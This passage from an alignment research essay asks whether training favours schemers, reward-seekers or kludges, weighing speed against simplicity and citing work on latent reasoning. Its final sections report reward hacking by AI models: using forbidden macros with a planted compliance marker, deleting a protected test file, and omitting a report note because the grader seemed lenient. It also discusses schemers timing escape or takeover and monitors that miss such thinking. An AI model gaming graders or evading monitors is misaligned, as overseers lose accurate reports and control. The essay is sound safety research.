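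bits needed to store the objective < r × steps needed to work it out again

With the invented numbers above, this is the same break-even rate of 3.3 bits a step. The post's author has the intuition that storing a fact is usually better than rediscovering it, because a program that searches for the fact has to consider several wrong candidates along the way. As evidence, the author cites chess programs, which need an exponential increase in computing power to match a few years of human improvements to the heuristics.

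The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because it assumes a rule for weighing running time against description length. Under Kt, a heuristic that cuts the required computation by a factor of a thousand is worth only about ten bits, and few chess heuristics could fit in ten bits. The evidence supports storing heuristics only if running time counts for much more than it does under Kt's logarithmic rule.

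The post also suggests why training might penalize long running times. Developers have a fixed budget, so if they let a policy run twice as long in each episode, they can train on only half as many episodes. They therefore have a reason to start with a short running time and increase it slowly until the policy performs well, which in effect sets a hard limit that rises during training.

### Which of these steps apply to a reward-seeker

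Much of the case against schemers doesn't apply to a reward-seeker with no hidden goal, because it doesn't reason about distant goals as they do and has no reason to test whether training is over. Two examples in the replies to the 2022 post illustrate this.

One commenter imagined an agent that developers train to keep diamonds safe. It learns that they judge it through cameras and starts fooling the cameras whenever it can. The commenter said a speed prior would offer no reassurance about this agent. The post's author agreed that the speed-prior argument doesn't apply here, since the agent isn't secretly pursuing another goal. An agent that works to satisfy the cameras is very nearly a reward-seeker.

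The other example is a chatbot that gets reward for good customer service. One version has the goal "do whatever it seems like humans want", sees that customers want politeness, and is polite. Another version wants to make paperclips, so it has to conclude that it should please its overseers for now before it works out that customers want politeness. The author observes that both versions have to see what the customers want, so a way to do this step quickly would help both. With "the grader" in place of "humans", the first version is a reward-seeker. A penalty on running time therefore puts only the paperclip-maker at a disadvantage in this comparison, because of its extra reasoning.

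The inequality also applies when the rival is a kludge. A kludge stores "be polite to customers" and a reward-seeker derives it, so the question is again whether storing the rule takes more resources than deriving it. But the reward-seeker is shorter and the kludge is faster, so neither is worse on both counts, as the fast schemer was. We can't conclude anything without knowing how much description length a longer running time is worth. The post's author claimed in the same exchange that, with sufficiently diverse environments, a fixed encoding of human values would be more efficient than working out the relevant part each time. That helps a kludge only if its responses compress to a similar size, which a thousand unrelated habits may not.

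The slowly rising limit also applies here, but its effect depends on how well the kludge performs. If a kludge performs well at 100 steps, developers following the procedure stop there and never reach the 400 steps a reward-seeker needs. If the kludge keeps failing hidden tests that a reward-seeker could have anticipated, they raise the limit until the reward-seeker fits. Memory weakens the argument against either kind of policy. The post's author accepts that when a network's memory lasts across episodes, the computing time for a thought is spread over all of them, and there may be no effective speed prior left.

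Another commenter pointed out that Hubinger's proof about minimal circuits uses no special property of deception and would work for any other property of the policy. So if an internal search settles on a reward-seeker for some task, the smallest circuit for the whole collection of tasks contains a reward-seeker, and even extreme pressure for speed doesn't guarantee a kludge. This argument assumes that the policy searches for other policies while it runs, which is a much stronger assumption than that it reasons about its task. A coding agent repairing `nthroot_mod` has no obvious need to search for other policies.

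### Whether larger models favor simplicity over speed

If the balance between length and time depends on how much computation a network has available, it may shift as models grow. The argument starts from double descent. In some experiments, a model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Hubinger (2019), in *Inductive biases stick around*, attributes the second fall to the inductive biases of training. Past the peak, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and training finds the ones its biases favor. If those biases roughly amount to a bias toward simplicity, then among models that fit the data perfectly, the larger ones are simpler.

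Larger models have more parameters, and Hubinger doubts that their Kolmogorov complexity is lower, because their weights contain a lot of noise. He means that they would be simpler if one could count only the "essential complexity". In *Musings on the Speed Prior* he connects this to running time by using model size as a proxy for computation. The fastest model that fits the data is then the smallest one that does, which is at the peak, where error on new data is highest.

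One can infer from Hubinger's two arguments that scale favors reward-seekers. A large network has computation to spare, so it can use an algorithm that is short but slow, while a small network has to use a faster and more elaborate one. This inference is no stronger than the double-descent evidence and the proxy it relies on.

In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disputed the evidence. He accepts that double descent happens in some situations but not that it happens in most realistic ones. Hubinger concludes from double descent that larger models are simpler, but Shah starts from the view that larger models are more complex and concludes that something strange is going on in double descent. Shah also expects powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterized, with too few parameters to fit all their data. Hubinger's claim covers only models with zero training error,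 and he says that larger models can be more complex before that point.

A commenter also noted that the double descent peak disappears when developers stop training as soon as performance on held-out data stops improving, and said that all realistic training does this. Hubinger replied that the broader lesson, that larger models have better inductive biases, could hold even without the peak. Chicago Booth reports that, in a statistical analysis by Polson and Sokolov, double descent appears only under some of the assumptions one could make about parameters before seeing the data.

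The proxy itself has a problem. In a comment on *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a reader objected that double-descent experiments typically vary a network's width, and networks of the same depth run at about the same speed. Extra width lets a network do more at once but not more steps in sequence, so it may not help much if working out what the grader rewards is a chain of inferences. Hubinger had anticipated part of this objection in the post, noting that the evidence against speed priors seems to disappear if depth is the measure. He cites findings that networks with a wide range of width-to-depth ratios perform about equally well.

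"Slow" can also mean slow to learn, which has little to do with running time. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) argues that double descent has the same cause as grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later starts to do well on new data. In both, according to the paper, inductive biases favor patterns that generalize better but take longer to learn. Such patterns may still be very quick to run, so the paper supports the idea that training can eventually replace memorized answers with general ones, but it leaves open whether this happens when the general ones take longer to compute.

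The most secure part of the scale argument doesn't depend on double descent. A deeper network may have room for the reward-seeker's extra steps where a small one doesn't, just as raising the limit from 399 steps to 400 made room for them in the example. This removes an obstacle to reward-seeking but doesn't show that training favors it. Developers could in principle restore the obstacle by penalizing computation, but this would reduce performance. For this reason, a *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, which summarizes a talk by Hubinger, considers a bias toward less computation unlikely to be a viable defense against schemers.

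## Carlsmith's estimate: a tenth of a percent of compute against a millionth of the parameters

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, roughly estimated how the compute used for extra reasoning compares with the parameters saved by a simpler goal. His estimate is for schemers, so it doesn't apply directly to reward-seekers and kludges, but the same method can be used for them. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and invites readers to attempt a more rigorous one.

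### The calculation

Suppose a network passes each input once through 1,000 layers, and that at most 10,000 serial steps fit into the pass. Before a schemer tries to score well, it has to conclude that a high score will serve its goal. Carlsmith supposes that this takes at least ten steps, and that the schemer does nothing toward its score until it has finished them, an argument he heard from Paul Christiano. The cost is then:

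10 steps / 10,000 steps = 0.1% of the compute

For the saving, Carlsmith starts with the size of a concept. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters spends at most 1% of them on concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts:

1% × 1 trillion / 10,000 = 1 million parameters per concept, or 0.0001% of the model

A schemer with a very simple goal could save at most this much compared with a policy that has "honesty" written out in full as its goal. The true saving is probably far smaller, since the goal can be a pointer to a concept the model already has. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal then saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

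The schemer therefore uses 0.1% of its compute on the extra reasoning to save 0.0001% of its parameters, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. With pointers the ratio is 20 million to 1. Carlsmith thinks it would be strange if the saved parameters mattered more than the extra compute, especially if both matter only through their effect on reward. Someone who believes that training favors simplicity for its own sake could suppose that it does so strongly enough to make up the difference, but Carlsmith sees no reason to suppose this. His best guess is that the extra reasoning is a larger disadvantage than the simpler goal is an advantage.

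Carlsmith says the calculation may not apply to three kinds of model. The first has more recurrent processing, meaning that it feeds results back through the same circuitry. The second can do the schemer's reasoning in parallel with work on the task. The third has a memory, so it doesn't have to decide again in every forward pass.

### Why speed favors reward-seekers over schemers

A reward-seeker never takes the ten steps, because it already wants the score. The comparison looks like this:

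- schemer's computation = strategic reasoning + grader inference + task
- reward-seeker's computation = grader inference + task
- kludge's computation = task

The first two lines both include grader inference, so it cancels when we compare them. The difference is the schemer's strategic reasoning, and ten steps cover only the part of it that takes the least computation. A schemer also has to check whether the time has come to escape or take over. Carlsmith thinks this could be hard for a model only somewhat better than humans if developers keep setting traps for it. He compares it to judging the right moment for a coup in a surveillance state whose police are constantly trying to trick people into attempting one. A schemer that sabotages its developers' work in the meantime needs more computation, since it must keep its cover story consistent.

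In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith suggests that reward-seekers may earn more reward than schemers because they need less reasoning of this kind. If gradient descent is sensitive to the difference, it might alter a schemer's goals even while the schemer scores well to protect them.

Developers could try to widen the gap with better traps, but these would require extra thought only from schemers, because reward-seekers have no escape to plan. Time pressure and limits on compute, which Carlsmith also mentions, make grader inference a greater disadvantage too, so they would push training away from both reward-seekers and schemers and toward kludges.

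### The same sum for reward-seekers and kludges

Compared with a model that has a kludge of many goals, a reward-seeking model must do extra work to infer what the grader rewards, but it has to represent only one goal. Carlsmith did not calculate this tradeoff, so the table applies his method to it using assumed values.

Ten steps might be enough to recall that hidden tests score tasks like the current one. Predicting how several fixes to `nthroot_mod` would score under several possible graders could take 100 steps or 1,000. Carlsmith notes that GPT-4 supposedly has about 120 layers, which would allow 1,200 steps at his ratio of ten per layer. The table therefore includes a total of 1,000 available steps as well as his 10,000.

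The saving depends on how many drives the kludge has. If each drive needs a pointer of 50 parameters, replacing three drives with one saves 100 parameters, and replacing about 20,000 drives with one saves a million. The last two columns show the share of steps divided by the share of a trillion parameters.

| Steps of grader inference | Steps available | Share of steps | Ratio if the goal saves 1,000,000 parameters | Ratio if it saves 100 |
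|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | No steps left for the task | No steps left for the task |

By this method the kludge wins in every row, by a factor of at least 1,000. Even in the first row, the result would reverse only if the kludge's drives took up a billion more parameters than the single pointer to reward, which means 20 million drives at 50 parameters each. If each drive came with a stored response of 10,000 parameters, 100,000 drives would be enough. That is still a lot, but it is easier to imagine for a model trained on a very wide range of tasks.

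Some recent evidence supports the low end of the parameter range. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics while training very few numbers, each of which shifts many weights in a direction fixed beforehand. Training 196 numbers raised a 7.6-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 40.3 to 53.2, while training all its parameters raised it to 55.2. Larger models needed smaller updates to get most of the benefit.

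So reinforcement learning can redirect a pretrained model with very little added information, at least when the model already has most of the skills. But Morris and colleagues measured performance, which doesn't show whether the model acquired a goal. They also used only one kind of grader, which checks for an exact match with the right answer. And if a goal can be installed with so little information, a heuristic probably can be too. In that case a moderately sized kludge also takes little information to specify, and the reward-seeker saves little by being simpler.

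### Serial steps, compute and parameters

The 1,000-to-1 ratio comes entirely from treating a share of serial steps as a share of compute. Working out what the grader rewards may take ten steps out of 10,000, but it uses 0.1% of the compute only if the rest of the network does nothing useful during those steps. A layer can run many computations in parallel. If this one takes up a thousandth of the network's width during the ten steps, it uses 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of the compute, the same share that a million parameters make up of the network's total.

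That assumption is more natural for a schemer, which has no reason to work for a high score until it decides it wants one. A reward-seeker repairing `nthroot_mod` can look for the missing special case while another part of the network estimates what the hidden tests cover. It needs both results only when it chooses between the narrow fix and the broad one.

Repetition matters as much as width. Carlsmith's sum charges for the reasoning in every forward pass, but later passes can draw on the intermediate results of earlier ones. Suppose a coding agent produces 10,000 tokens and works out what the grader rewards only once, in ten steps. Even if everything else waits during those steps, the cost falls to 0.00001% of the episode's compute, a tenth of the million-parameter saving. If the saving is only 100 parameters, the kludge still wins by 1,000 to 1. (Keeping the conclusion for later episodes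 is another matter, since it then takes up storage.)

Carlsmith also weighs a percentage of compute directly against a percentage of parameters, as if the two were worth the same. Other rules give the opposite answer. Under Levin's Kt, going from 9,990 steps to 10,000 adds only about 0.0014 bits, so making the goal even one bit shorter far outweighs the extra steps. But Carlsmith is mainly concerned with how else a network could use those resources to earn reward, which Kt doesn't measure. For that purpose his equal weighting has some justification, because in a conventional network each parameter is used in about the same amount of arithmetic per token, so a part with 0.1% of the parameters does roughly 0.1% of the computing.

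The two come apart when a network reuses its parameters. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured by how much. They trained language models in which one block of layers runs several times in a row, and compared them with ordinary models of the same depth. The compute per token was nearly the same, but the looped models had as little as 31% of the parameters. Across 116 training runs, the following formula fitted how well the models predicted text:

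effective parameters = parameters used once + r^φ × parameters in the loop

Here r is the number of times the block runs. If φ were 1, running a block again would be as good as adding a new one, and if φ were 0, it would add nothing. The researchers found a φ of 0.46, so running a block four times was worth about 1.9 separate blocks.

The rate depends on how developers build and train the network, so a given percentage of compute doesn't correspond to a fixed number of parameters. When the researchers sent the training signal back through only the later loops, a common way to save compute, φ fell to 0.38. When they added parallel pathways between loops, it rose to 0.65.

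Still, these differences are small next to a factor of 1,000. In a network that consists entirely of a loop, a φ of 0.46 makes an extra 0.1% of compute worth about 0.046% of the parameters. In a trillion-parameter model that is 460 million parameters, or 380 million at the lowest measured rate, while the simplicity of reward as a goal saves at most one million. This extrapolates the formula well beyond the much smaller models that Schwethelm and colleagues trained. They also found no consistent differences on math word problems or simple reasoning tasks, so the rate for reasoning, which grader inference needs, remains unknown. But unless that rate is hundreds of times lower, the result depends less on the exchange rate than on how much compute grader inference uses.

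### Slack

Even a large difference between the compute and parameter fractions doesn't matter if training is insensitive to both. Carlsmith uses "slack" for the degree to which training tolerates policies that earn less reward than they could. He compares low-slack training to a financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind in generating profits, and high-slack training to one where employees drink martinis at lunch and only have to make some money sometimes. One policy he says could survive high-slack training is a model that wastes a lot of time thinking before it pursues reward. A reward-seeker that spends too long working out what the grader rewards would be an example.

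Results from board games suggest that a tenth of a percent of compute might matter little. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* cites Jones (2021), who found that in simple board games, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins only about two-thirds of the time. If the odds of winning are proportional to compute, which would fit that result, a player with 0.1% more compute wins 50.025% of its games. An observer would need about 16 million games to distinguish this from an even match at two standard errors. Gradient descent can add up weak signals over a long training run, but it would be adding up many stronger signals at the same time.

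Carlsmith says that if the speed cost and the simplicity benefit are both too small to matter, the prediction depends on how likely each kind of policy seemed before considering them.

In the comparison with kludges, slack affects some rows of the table more than others. Spending 0.1% of the steps on the grader could well be too little to affect training, but a policy that spent 10% of them this way, holding up all other computation, would probably do noticeably worse at hard tasks. The largest simplicity benefit in the table is a millionth of the model, which might be too small to affect even strict training. Differences in the score itself are more likely to have an effect. If inferring what hidden tests cover turns failure into success in even a few percent of episodes, that gain would probably matter more than a tenth of a percent of compute.

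The amount of slack is still a guess. In 2023 Carlsmith thought pretraining had less of it than reinforcement learning. He also suggested that developers could reduce slack by training for longer and on more data. Reinforcement learning has grown since then, so small inefficiencies may now be a bigger disadvantage.

### The brick-stackers

Carlsmith has another argument against schemers that doesn't depend on counting steps. He compares two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years. One does it for a large payment at the end, which he will spend on making paperclips. The other loves stacking bricks. Carlsmith would bet on the second to stack better as well as faster, because that person has tastes and habits concerned with the bricks themselves, while the first has to rely on reasoning about how good stacking serves a distant purpose.

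He finds the argument "fairly speculative" and gives it little weight. Humans have competing desires, such as for sleep and pleasure, and they discount the distant future, so they would struggle to sustain a million-year commitment for any external reward. An AI system may have neither problem. Many people also work very effectively for purely instrumental reasons.

Carlsmith groups reward-seekers with the brick-lover, since both care directly about what training measures. Compared with a kludge, however, a reward-seeker has an extra step of reasoning, because it cares about the inspector's score and attends to the bricks only as a means to it, while a kludge is a bundle of tastes about bricks. If the argument works at all, it favors the kludge on familiar tasks with a sound grader. It works less well when the inspector makes mistakes. In an earlier use of the example, Carlsmith imagines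 that a long-serving stacker would acquire a visceral revulsion toward badly stacked bricks. That revulsion would be a handicap if the inspector gave full marks to a crooked wall, as a faulty test does when it passes only incorrect code.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, uses the same example to describe a change that could happen during training. A schemer that never needs to do anything except get reward might become a reward-seeker as its other propensities atrophy. The same process could turn a reward-seeker into a kludge if its tasks were so uniform that thinking about the grader never changed what it did.

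## What fits in one forward pass: depth, capacity and unwritten inference

A policy that works out what the grader rewards within a forward pass takes exactly as long as one that ignores the grader, although counting serial steps, as Carlsmith does, makes this inference look like a delay. A standard transformer performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter in use on every token, whether the token is a closing bracket or the answer to an exam question. Attention, the mechanism through which each token draws on earlier ones, adds some computation that depends on the length of the text, not its subject.

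In one forward pass, working out what the grader rewards can use up only layers and capacity, which the task may also need. If the task leaves enough of both free, using them this way can't lower the score.

### Depth and width

GPT-3, a 2020 model whose dimensions OpenAI published, has 96 layers, and each layer passes 12,288 numbers, called activations, per token to the next. The number of layers, or depth, limits how many steps the network can run in sequence, and the number of activations per layer, or width, limits how much it can do in parallel.

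A network that is short of width can keep a coarser summary of what the grader likes. A summary that took up 12 of GPT-3's 12,288 activations would use 0.1% of the width, and probably less in practice, because networks can let concepts overlap, though this causes some interference. A shortage of depth is harder to work around. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it cannot fit a chain of 97 steps that each need their own layer into one forward pass, however simple the steps are.

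Later tokens can reuse only part of the computation done at earlier ones, because attention at each layer reads what earlier tokens had computed by the layer below. If a conclusion about the grader first appears at layer 60, every later token can use it from layer 61 upwards, but not in its first 60 layers. Information from the top of the network can return to the bottom only through a written token. That token need not mention the grader. Once a coding agent has written the first line of the broad fix to `nthroot_mod`, for example, later passes can read the decision from that line. Without help from written tokens, no chain of inference can be longer than the network is deep, even over a transcript of 10,000 tokens.

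### What a fixed number of layers can compute

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC0, if the transformer's depth is fixed and the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC0 consists of the problems that threshold circuits can solve with fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length.

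TC0 includes counting, sorting and multiplying, because all of these split into parts that a circuit can handle at the same time. It seems to exclude some problems that people find easy but slow, such as working out the final arrangement of five cups after a long series of swaps. The obvious method is to follow the swaps one at a time. Barrington showed in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in a class called NC1, whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. So if NC1 is larger than TC0, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the cup problem for every number of swaps.

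Complexity theorists generally believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody had proved it when Merrill and Sabharwal published their results. A proof would make the theorem unconditional but would change little about grader inference, because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while a real network has a particular depth and a real prompt has a particular length. The theorem doesn't give the number of swaps a 96-layer network can follow.

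Merrill and Sabharwal came closer to giving one in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). They proved that a transformer can solve the cup problem, and others like it, if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. The method is to combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on:

rounds needed ≈ log₂(number of swaps)

A thousand swaps take about 10 rounds and a million take about 20, and each round takes a few layers. Extra width can't replace these layers, since a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a power of the input length. Transformers trained on problems of this type needed a depth that closely matched the theory.

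Pairing works because five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so the network can represent the combined effect of each pair of swaps before it has computed the arrangement they apply to. An inference that moves between a few possibilities, such as whether the grader is a test suite, a reward model or both, should be possible to shorten in the same way. An inference with open-ended intermediate results, such as the values of a program's variables, may not be. The depth limit therefore counts against reward-seekers only if working out what the grader rewards requires a long chain of the second kind of inference.

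### Which parts of grader inference need depth

For the `nthroot_mod` repair, the reward-seeker's extra work has about four stages, each dependent on the one before: identify the kind of grader, recall what such graders check, predict how each candidate fix would score, and pick the best. Ten candidate fixes and five possible graders require 50 predictions, but none depends on another, so a wide enough network can make them all at once. Threshold circuits can add up weighted scores and find the largest in a few layers. Doubling the number of candidates therefore roughly doubles the capacity needed but leaves the depth about the same.

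The first two stages are mostly recognition. A repository with a test folder, a bug report in a familiar format and an instruction to leave certain files alone are clues that automated tests will score the work. A network can weigh many clues together, much as it recognizes which language a text is in. Judging whether the hidden tests include non-prime values of p may also require only weighing clues. The judgment becomes serial if each clue leads to the next, for example if the report mentions an older bug whose fix came with tests that used composite numbers.

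Predicting a score can require much more depth. To know whether a candidate passes a particular test, the policy may have to follow the code line by line, with each line depending on the values the last one produced. A shortcut through pairing is unlikely to work for programs in general, but an agent with access to a computer can run the code instead of simulating it. All three policies need this computation, the deepest in the example, because an instruction-follower also has to know whether its code works and a kludge has to notice when its code doesn't. The part that only the reward-seeker needs looks wide and fairly shallow.

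This analysis describes an efficient way to do the inference. Trained networks may do it less efficiently or not at all, so it matters how much reasoning they can do in practice without writing it out.

### How much unwritten reasoning models manage

The usual test is a question that requires several facts in sequence, which the model must answer immediately. "In which year was this opera's composer born?" takes two steps, or hops, because the model has to identify the composer before it can find the year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research ran such a test in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), where "no-CoT" means without a written chain of thought. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. GPT-4, almost three years older, managed about 10% and 4%. Every model scored at or near chance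 on four-hop questions.

Grader inference also takes three hops, from the prompt to the type of grader, then to what that grader rewards, and then to the best candidate. If it were as hard as Greenblatt's questions, the best model in that test would have got it wrong about two times in three. It is probably easier, because training repeats the same few types of grader many thousands of times, whereas Greenblatt's questions combined facts that rarely occur together so that models couldn't answer from memory.

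Some of the difficulty comes from limited parallel computation. In December 2025, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 easy competition mathematics problems, again without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included meaningless filler before the answer, such as a list of numbers. The filler can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, because it carries no intermediate results back to the bottom of the network, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. An agent that writes thousands of tokens of code also has many spare positions, because brackets, indentation and repeated variable names need little computation. It could in principle spread its inference about the grader over them.

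The limit is also rising. Greenblatt estimated that Opus 4.5, without writing out its reasoning, could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a good high-school contestant 3.5 minutes, and that this time had doubled about every nine months. (A model estimated the human times.) Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If so, better pretraining makes a policy more able to infer, without writing, what the grader rewards, before reinforcement learning has rewarded it for doing so.

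Facts learned late in training may be harder to combine within a single forward pass. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) fine-tuned models on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and they already knew the other. A reward-seeker that has learned a quirk of one company's reward model also has to recognize that company's tasks. If it learned these things in separate episodes late in training, it may not connect them within a pass. The contrastive documents that Højmark and colleagues used changed an o3 checkpoint's behavior, but o3 reasons in writing before it answers, so their result doesn't settle whether a single pass is enough.

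### Whether models have layers to spare

A model that uses all its layers for the task would have to give some up to think about the grader. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found signs that models don't use all their layers well. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, layers in the second half of the network changed the activations much less than layers in the first half, and skipping these later layers did less damage to subsequent computation. The researchers found no evidence that models used more of their depth to combine partial results on questions with more hops. Deeper models seemed to spread similar computations over more layers than shallow models did.

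The finding can support either side. If later layers make only fine adjustments, they have room for a few steps of inference about the grader without taking much computation from the task. This weakens the argument that the computation needed offsets the simplicity of reward as a goal. But if training fails to build long chains of inference even for questions that need them, it may also fail to build a long chain about the grader. The spare layers would then let a policy infer what the grader rewards with little extra computation, but they wouldn't make such a policy easy for training to find.

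Long chains might be hard to learn because the training signal shrinks as it passes through more layers. In transformers, as in the image-recognition networks called residual networks, each layer adds its output to its input, so information can bypass any layer and take a huge number of paths of different lengths. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) measured how much of the training signal reached the weights along paths of each length. In a 110-layer residual network, most of it came through paths only 10 to 34 layers long.

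This is some of the best evidence that gradient descent may be biased toward short serial computations independently of their effect on reward, a possibility raised in the exchange with Thornley. The evidence comes from image classifiers, and nobody has shown that this bias determines which of two equally scoring language-model policies training produces. The bias would also act only on depth, so it would not affect shallow work done in parallel, which is what most of the reward-seeker's extra work looks like.

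Training can also replace a deep computation with a shallow one. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), by Bingbin Liu and colleagues, reports experiments in which transformers learned to track the state of simple machines using far fewer layers than the machines took steps. Some of these shortcuts were exact in theory, but the trained versions were brittle on unfamiliar inputs. If the same happens with grader inference, training might keep a policy's attention to the grader but find a quick approximation that predicts the training graders well and new graders badly, so that the policy would behave like a reward-seeker during training and more like a kludge afterwards.

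### Reading grader awareness from activations

In 2026 Anthropic began to report cases in which its models' activations contained thoughts about a grader that never appeared in their text. The main tool is a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in detail. It consists of two language models. The first receives the activations at one token, taken from a middle-to-late layer of the model under study, and writes a short description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both to reduce the error:

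error = average of ‖h − rebuild(describe(h))‖²

The autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in h, the original list of activations. Always guessing the average would recover 0%.

The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they are sometimes partly invented. Given a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over neighboring tokens. They also tested whether the descriptions pick out something that affects behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to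 the model's own activations at that one token. The rhyme changed about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house". So a model can settle on a plan without writing it down and act on it several words later, as a reward-seeker that never mentions the grader would also have to do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two cases from training and calls such cases rare. In the first, the model used macros, which the task forbade, and put an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. Some descriptions of the activations at that point referred to a marker meant to signal compliance to potential checkers, and other descriptions contained guesses about how the grader worked. In the second, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, and thoughts about the grader appeared at roughly 10% of tokens. But that task's prompt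 specified where most of the reward came from, so the model had little left to infer about the main criterion.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes a sample of tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes. Researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's own output in each episode, decoded the activations of a middle layer into descriptions, and had a classifier judge whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader or its criteria. In about 5% of episodes, the classifier found such reasoning even though the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. A second classifier looked for exploitative awareness, meaning that the model adapted its behavior to game the grader instead of doing the task as intended. It found this in 0.5% of all sampled episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading. Anthropic doesn't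 trust the method to give precise rates and thinks the 5% could be too low.

The sampling is one reason. If thoughts about the grader are present at a fraction f of tokens, the chance that 50 random tokens include at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰

The probability of detection is 99.5% for f = 10%, as in the deleted-test case, but 39% for f = 1% and 5% for f = 0.1%. A policy that worked out what the grader rewards once, over ten tokens of a 10,000-token episode, would therefore escape detection 95% of the time. The method is much better at finding policies that consider the grader throughout an episode than those whose inference takes the fewest tokens.

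### How awareness changed during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, examines coding tasks more closely. The researchers divided the training environments by how easily a policy could exploit a model acting as judge. Unwritten awareness was much more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Awareness also increased during training, mainly in the same environments, and most of the increase was in what the researchers call nominal awareness, in which the model merely represents that a grader exists. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

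To check the autoencoder, the researchers recorded activations on pairs of short prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned grading, and used the differences as directions for grader awareness. Activations in the high-risk environments were closer to these directions, especially in episodes that the autoencoder had flagged. Another standard tool, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a fixed list of learned features, did not detect grader awareness in either Mythos Preview or this model. Anthropic suspects that the concept is too complex for the sparse autoencoder's features to capture. The training analyses also used a version of the model that differs from the released one in important ways.

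If representing the grader took up room that these tasks needed, we would expect training to reduce it wherever it didn't improve reward. The rise in awareness in high-risk environments suggests that it helped there, or at least did no noticeable harm. The low rate elsewhere is harder to interpret. Training may have kept awareness down because it takes up room, or the prompts in those environments may contain fewer of the clues that trigger it.

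System cards from later in 2026 show that awareness of grading also appears outside coding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists themes from transcripts flagged by monitoring, and the first is that the model represented tasks as graded evaluations. In one transcript, the model was checking expenses and noticed that two policy rules counted the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. Its decoded activations, however, included the idea that the grader might be lenient and probably wouldn't care, and the final report left out the note. If the description is accurate, the thought about the grader saved the model some work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has an example from a simulated conversation with a lonely and dependent user. The model behaved well and declined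 to make major decisions for the user, while descriptions of its activations referred to scoring and reward models. Both examples come from early snapshots and from transcripts chosen because they looked concerning, so they don't show how common such thoughts are.

### What the readings reveal about cost

These results show that a policy can represent a grader without writing any tokens about it. They also give a rough upper limit on depth. The Opus 4.8 readings came from a middle layer, so the computation that produced the awareness had finished by then, and the remaining layers could use the result or work on the task. The signs of awareness appeared on ordinary code as well as on text addressed to the user, which is consistent with the model thinking about the grader while it works on the task, without interrupting it.

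The readings can't show how much inference took place. A description such as "the grader likely won't care" reads like a conclusion, but the autoencoder turns every activation into sentences, including activations that reflect a simple association. Over long training, a model could learn to link minor bookkeeping errors with lenient scoring without reasoning about it in any particular episode. Such a link is closer to a stored heuristic than to grader inference. Nominal awareness, the most common kind, may be only recognition that a prompt looks like a training task. In the macro case, the guesses about what the grader checks are closer to the calculation a reward-seeker needs, but such guesses are much rarer in the reports.

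A model can represent a grader without aiming at its reward. Anthropic audited 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities on several versions of Opus 5. In sixteen of them, the model found a way to score more points but decided against it, for instance because it would be gaming the test. In those cases, the model had worked out at least some of what the grader rewards and used that knowledge to avoid cheating.

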